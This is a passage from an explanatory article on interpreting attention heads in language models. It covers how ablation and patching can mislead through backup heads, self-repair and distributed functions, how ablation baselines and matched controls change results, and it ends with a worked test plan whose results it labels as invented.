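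A later version fixes this by using the actual attention weight. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) treat each combination of component and channel as a separate signal. They rank the signals by their estimated effect on the weight, then remove them in order until the weight falls below a threshold. For sentences like Wang and colleagues' example about Mary and John, the later version reduced the average number of connections in a trace from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. The procedure doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set of signals, because removing them in a different order might require fewer.

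The new traces show that a head can attend to the right token using different cues. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, responds to that mark. When the correct name comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", that mark can't identify it, so the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Target attention mass could be equally high for both sentences, even though a change in wording might remove one set of cues but not the other.

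These labels are less certain than the traces. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and a separate step checked whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing means only that the description fits better than chance, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. The method also sets its threshold by a rule of thumb, and it doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to write a signal.

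### When one head is the wrong unit

The four heads from Haiku are too few to show how common each kind of behaviour is, and Luger and colleagues chose them partly because they were interesting. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced versions of the tool for over 36,000 heads in 37 models, so other researchers can now look for more examples. According to the instructions for Anthropic's *headvis* code, its metrics for comparing heads need only attention weights or scores, but feature attributions need a trained dictionary. A researcher without one can find a head with an unusual pattern, but may not be able to explain a case like "Ivory" and "a".

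A function might also be spread over several heads, so that none of them makes sense alone. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each feature could use a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They describe the work as preliminary, and the evidence is indirect because it depends on how well the replacement represents the original layer. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some functions are spread out this way, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

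Clearer evidence comes from small transformers trained on a task with a known solution. In *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, the models had to track several independent quantities in a sequence. The task determined the heads' total contribution but not how they divided it. Some heads specialised in one quantity, some combined to track one, and others contributed to several. Individual attention maps could therefore look meaningless even when the heads together performed the predicted computation. The paper recovers that computation with a measure that combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write.

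## What ablation and patching add, and where they mislead

Ablation and patching have a better reputation than attention weights because they change the model instead of only observing it. But their results also depend on the researcher's choices, and both methods can miss things. For example, if several heads share a function, removing one of them may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the removed head has no function.

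### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose heads A and B can both copy "Lima" to the end of "Ben lives in". Each adds 4 to the logit of "Lima" when it writes. The rest of the model gives "Oslo" a logit of 3 and "Lima" a logit of 0.

| Heads removed | Logit of "Lima" if both heads always write | Logit of "Lima" if B writes only when A hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
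| A and B | 0 | 0 |

In both cases the model answers "Lima" until both heads are ablated, and then it answers "Oslo". If both heads always write, ablating one lowers the logit from 8 to 4, but if B is a backup, the logit stays the same. B could work this way if it sits in a later layer and its query matches the records only while no city has reached the final position.

Kadem and Zheng point out that Jacovi and Goldberg's criteria for faithful explanations assume that removing a component has the same effect whatever else is present. The backup head breaks that assumption, because the effects of removing each head alone add up to 0, while removing both has an effect of 4. Testing every pair of heads would reveal this, but a model with 1,000 heads has about 500,000 pairs, and testing pairs could still miss a job shared by three heads.

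### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small in 2022, in their study of sentences about Mary and John. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traces the work that followed. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, compensate for one another, and called this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda later attributed part of self-repair to normalisation, which rescales what remains after a removal, and part to a few neurons that usually oppose the removed head. They doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism.

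*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backup heads in GPT-2 small hide the effect of removing other heads. The model's preference for the correct name was 2.57 logits. Removing the three name movers changed it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

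To find backups without testing every combination, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then ranked the remaining heads by how much the effect of removing each one had grown. They scored the ranking by the chance that it places a random backup above a random non-backup, where guessing gives 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for removing heads one at a time from the intact model and 0.665 for the best of the other methods that use only the intact model. This is good evidence that a standard ablation study would have missed most of the backups. However, the method requires the researcher to already know which heads to remove first.

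Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backup components switch on when another component is removed. They argue that many of these components counteract the other one all the time, and that removing it only leaves them less to counteract. For example, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small performs copy suppression, and it has less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models that had to judge whether a statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values and measured how much 81 later components contributed at each value. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those changed in the opposite direction from the neurons. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped.

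The result covers one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights clearly promote or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule. Some backups may still be dormant, but whether or not they are, the effect of removing one head understates what that head was doing.

### Functions spread over many heads and layers

Ablating one head can also have little effect when many heads each do a small part of the work. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked models to name the main object in a photograph while blocking one head at a time from passing on image information. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's logit.

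Kim and colleagues then blocked many heads at once, in different combinations, and fitted a linear model that predicts the logit from which heads are intact. It explained over 77% of the variation on average in each of the ten models they tested. They had to remove far more heads to eliminate the answer than they had to keep to preserve it, which suggests that the models have spare routes to the answer. But the good linear fit also suggests that many heads each add a small amount to the logit, with little compensation between them.

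In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) found a similar spread across layers in Laya, a small model that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, their fine-tuned version followed the name 66.9% of the time. The model computes each option's score at a marker token, so they blocked attention from the markers to the names.

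| Attention to names blocked in | Followed the name |
|---|---|
| No layers | 66.9% |
| Layer 16, the most effective single layer | 25.7% |
| Layers 14 to 17 | 16.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions was 90.0% with the four layers blocked and 90.3% without the block. In those layers, blocking the markers' attention to the descriptions instead raised the rate at which the model followed the name to about 86%. Blocking other connections, such as those from the markers to the question or to the other options, never changed the rate by more than 5.9 points in any four-layer window. Blocking a single layer never matched the effect of blocking all four, and removing any one head lowered the rate by at most 8.8 points. A researcher who tested only single heads would have concluded that this shortcut has no clear location in the network.

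### What to put in a head's place

Zero ablation removes a head's entire output, while mean ablation removes only the part that varies between prompts. If a head adds 5 to a logit on one prompt and 4 on average, zero ablation removes 5 and mean ablation removes 1. Resampled ablation substitutes the head's output on another prompt, so the result depends on which prompt is used.

Ahmad and colleagues put all three on one scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. Let m be the midpoint, 4, and Δ the second value minus the first, −4. Replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

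λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron's activation is unchanged, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it takes its value for the opposite statement. The table also shows a second pair of statements, with activations of 4.5 and 3.5.

| Replacement | Dose, activations 6 and 2 | Dose, activations 4.5 and 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean, 4.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Value from a donor prompt, 3 | −0.5 | −2 |
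| Zero | −2 | −8 |

For the second pair, replacing the neuron's value with its mean hardly changes it, while setting it to zero changes it 4.5 times as much as swapping in the value for the opposite statement. A study that averages over prompts combines the effects of these different-sized changes.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* prefers mean ablation because zeroing a head's output gives later layers abnormal inputs, which makes the head look more important than it is. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) chose zero ablation because mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads, and because the paper studies what happens when a group is switched off completely. Both choices are reasonable given what each paper studies.

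Retrieval claims are about information that varies with the text, so replacing a head's output with its mean, or with its output on a donor prompt, tests them better than zeroing does. Zeroing would wrongly count as retrieval the head in Shan and colleagues' small counting model that only had to supply a constant signal. The reference prompts also need different answers, because if every answer is "Lima", the average output still contains "Lima".

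The choice of replacement sometimes makes little difference. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) replaced attention patterns in 180 small transformers with either uniform attention or each head's average pattern. The trend was the same for both, whether the patterns were replaced in all heads at once or in one head at a time.

### Necessary and sufficient components

In the example with two redundant heads, patching either one into a run that lacks the answer would restore "Lima", so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. By contrast, the model needs both heads of an induction circuit, so restoring only one has no effect.

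Patching and ablation also measure different quantities. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) gives a formula for each. If a head adds α_A to the answer's score on prompt A and α_B on prompt B, patching its output from A into B changes the score by α_A − α_B, while zeroing it on B changes the score by −α_B. If α_A is 5 and α_B is 4, patching changes the score by 1 and zeroing changes it by −4. This is one reason the same head in TabPFN had its largest patching and ablation effects at different layers in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

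Khemais compared the tests on five pairs of sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the pair about Anna and Mike, patching six heads reproduced the full difference between the two sentences. When Khemais zeroed the same six heads in both sentences, 76% of the difference remained. Patching these heads was enough to change the answer, even though the model mostly worked without them. In the other four pairs, 17% to 40% of the difference remained.

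Patching can also show when information moves. Khan and colleagues copied the markers' states from a run with the original names into a run with swapped names. Before layer 13, this restored less than 5% of the lost preference for the correct description. By layer 16, it restored 90% on one set of questions and 70% on another. Copying the states at the names worked in early layers but not in later ones. Together with the attention-blocking results, this is strong evidence that attention moves information from the names to the markers in the middle layers.

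### General damage and matched controls

A large drop after removing heads may only mean that the model no longer works properly. Khan and colleagues ranked heads by how much they promoted the name shortcut, then removed more and more of them. The table shows the model's accuracy on ordinary questions and how often it followed the name on two kinds of question that they hadn't used for the ranking.

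| Intervention | Followed the name | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Top 20 heads removed | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| Top 80 heads removed | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| 80 random heads removed | 66.8% | 85.2% |
| Attention to names blocked in layers 14 to 17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |

Without the top 80 heads, the model gets most ordinary questions wrong, so part of the effect on the shortcut comes from a general failure at the task. Only the accuracy on ordinary questions shows this. A comparison with 80 random heads makes the top 80 seem specific to the shortcut. Blocking the attention to names had a larger effect on the shortcut without this loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

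Random heads are a fair control only if they resemble the selected ones. In Li and colleagues' image-retrieval experiment, ablating random heads from the same layers as the selected heads did more damage than ablating random heads from anywhere in the model. Matching by layer can also fail when the selected heads make up most of a layer, because, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* notes, the control then has to include some of those heads.

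Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them hurt task performance and shifted the model's output. Removing these sets identified the backups with a score of 0.40, which is no better than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to any disturbance of that size.

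Removing the lowest-ranked heads, as Gema and colleagues did for LOCOS, is a poor substitute because those heads may suppress the behaviour. When Khan and colleagues removed their ten lowest-ranked heads, the model followed the name more often, 82.5% of the time.

### Why a clean effect does not identify the algorithm

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined whether heads that pass the usual tests also carry the computation that researchers attribute to them. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B had to add or subtract clock times. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Restoring the leading head's normal output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. A simple classifier could also identify the kind of task in the prompt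 from Qwen's selected heads, with 77% to 91% accuracy.

The leading head passes on something general about the prompt, rather than the instruction to add, and this makes several candidate answers more likely. To test whether the head tells the model to add or subtract, Quirke copied its state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. When Quirke copied the state from another subtraction prompt as a control, the log-probability of the same answer rose by 1.338.

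None of the heads Quirke tested this way transferred a computation cleanly, but the full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. A check on three small models trained for the purpose found a transferable state in one of them. The results therefore don't rule out such a state in the larger models, but they do show that a head can be necessary, informative and repairable without performing the function it is labeled with.

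### Where attention measures work well

Attention is a good source of hypotheses for some questions. In two studies, it was informative about where information came from or which layers used it, but not about which heads mattered. In Khan and colleagues' model, blocking attention from markers to names tended to matter more in layers where that attention was stronger, with a rank correlation of 0.73 over 13 overlapping windows of layers. For individual heads, the correlation between attention to the name and the effect of removal was 0.01. Kim and colleagues also found no clear relationship for heads, but attention to a part of the image correlated at 0.70 with that part's contribution to the answer.

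Researchers can also calibrate attention against interventions. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) wanted to identify which parts of an image a model relies on while it writes out its reasoning. Blocking each part in turn would be too slow, so they did it for 2,000 training examples and fitted a linear formula, with one coefficient per head, that predicts the effects from attention weights. The table compares methods for Qwen3-VL-8B by how well their scores agree with measured ablation effects.

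| Method | Agreement with ablation | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Attention averaged over all heads | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 2.80 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 1.90 |
| AttnLRP, which traces relevance back through the layers | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| Attention with a learned coefficient per head | 0.72 | 0.02 |

Averaged attention is barely better than random scores. When the attention weights are calibrated by weighting each head according to ablation results, they match the best slow method with about a hundredth of the computation. Results were similar in GLM-4.1V-9B, where calibration raised the score from 0.41 to 0.70. Calibrated attention can therefore replace most ablations in a large screen, though it needs to be checked again for each new model or task.

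Predicting errors requires even less, because a correlation is enough. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, score each row of attention by

1 − Σ_j a_j²

which is 0 when one token gets all the weight and approaches 1 as attention spreads out. For weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.48. They average this over all heads and treat a high value as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

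Across five models and five datasets, the average AUROC was 0.736, so a randomly chosen wrong answer had more diffuse attention than a randomly chosen right one about 74% of the time. The best alternative that needs no training, another score based on attention, reached 0.685. The model's stated confidence reached 0.655, and the uncertainty of its next-token predictions 0.646. A classifier trained on the model's internal states in one domain and tested in another reached 0.739.

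The advantage doesn't hold for every model. Next-token uncertainty worked better for Llama-3.1-8B, and a measure of information flow worked better for Gemma-4-12B. Ostmeier and colleagues suggest that concentrated attention reflects patterns that became well established during training. Some of the signal might instead come from longer or harder prompts, or from idle heads that attend to a sink token. That would matter for explaining the errors, but people could still use the score to choose which answers to double-check.

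### A test plan for "this head retrieves the answer"

Suppose a researcher suspects that one head retrieves the city in prompts like "Ben lives in". They write 400 prompts, each with four records in random order, and set 200 aside. The results below are invented.

1. **Measure the attention.** From the final token, the head puts an average of 0.60 of its attention on the right city, and its peak is there in 90% of prompts. An even spread over 23 tokens would give 0.04. This excludes the possibility that the first example was a fluke.

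2. **Run a control prompt.** The researcher changes only the name in the question, from Ben to Cara. The weight on "Lima" falls to 0.05 and the weight on "Rome" rises to 0.58. This excludes a head that attends to a fixed position or to a conspicuous word whatever the question is.

3. **Check the write direction.** The head adds 3.0 to the logit of the right city and about 0.25 to the others. This excludes a sink, which would add almost nothing, and a head that suppresses what it reads. The researcher then keeps the attention weights fixed and swaps the values at "Lima" and "Rome", and the head now promotes "Rome". This excludes a head that promotes the answer whatever the record contains. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) used a similar shuffle on a head that opposes the right answer, and the opposition weakened, so it depended on what the head read.

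4. **Ablate with matched controls.** The researcher replaces the head's output with its average over prompts with many different cities. Accuracy falls only from 96% to 94%, which could mean that the head is unimportant or that others do the same job. Removing the four next-best heads instead leaves 85%, and removing this head as well leaves 30%. Five random heads from the same layers leave 93%, and without the selected five the model still names capital cities as well as before. These controls exclude general damage and an effect of the layers. The claim also has to change, because the head is one of a group that the model needs.

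5. **Patch the group.** The researcher takes a second prompt that differs only in that Ben lives in Cairo, and copies the five heads' outputs from it into the original run. The answer changes to "Cairo" in most cases. When the second prompt changes Ana's city instead, the answer stays the same. This excludes heads that only supply a constant signal. Copying only the values that the heads read at Ben's city has nearly the same effect, which excludes the possibility that they get the city from another token.

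6. **Test held-out inputs.** The researcher writes down predictions before running anything. This is a useful discipline, since 9 of the 12 predictions that Khan and colleagues could score turned out to be wrong, including where the model reads the names. The 200 unused prompts exclude a lucky choice of heads. New kinds of prompt then separate rival rules. In "Lima is home to Ben", the city comes before the name, so a group that copies the city after a matching name should fail, while one that finds the matching person's city should still succeed.
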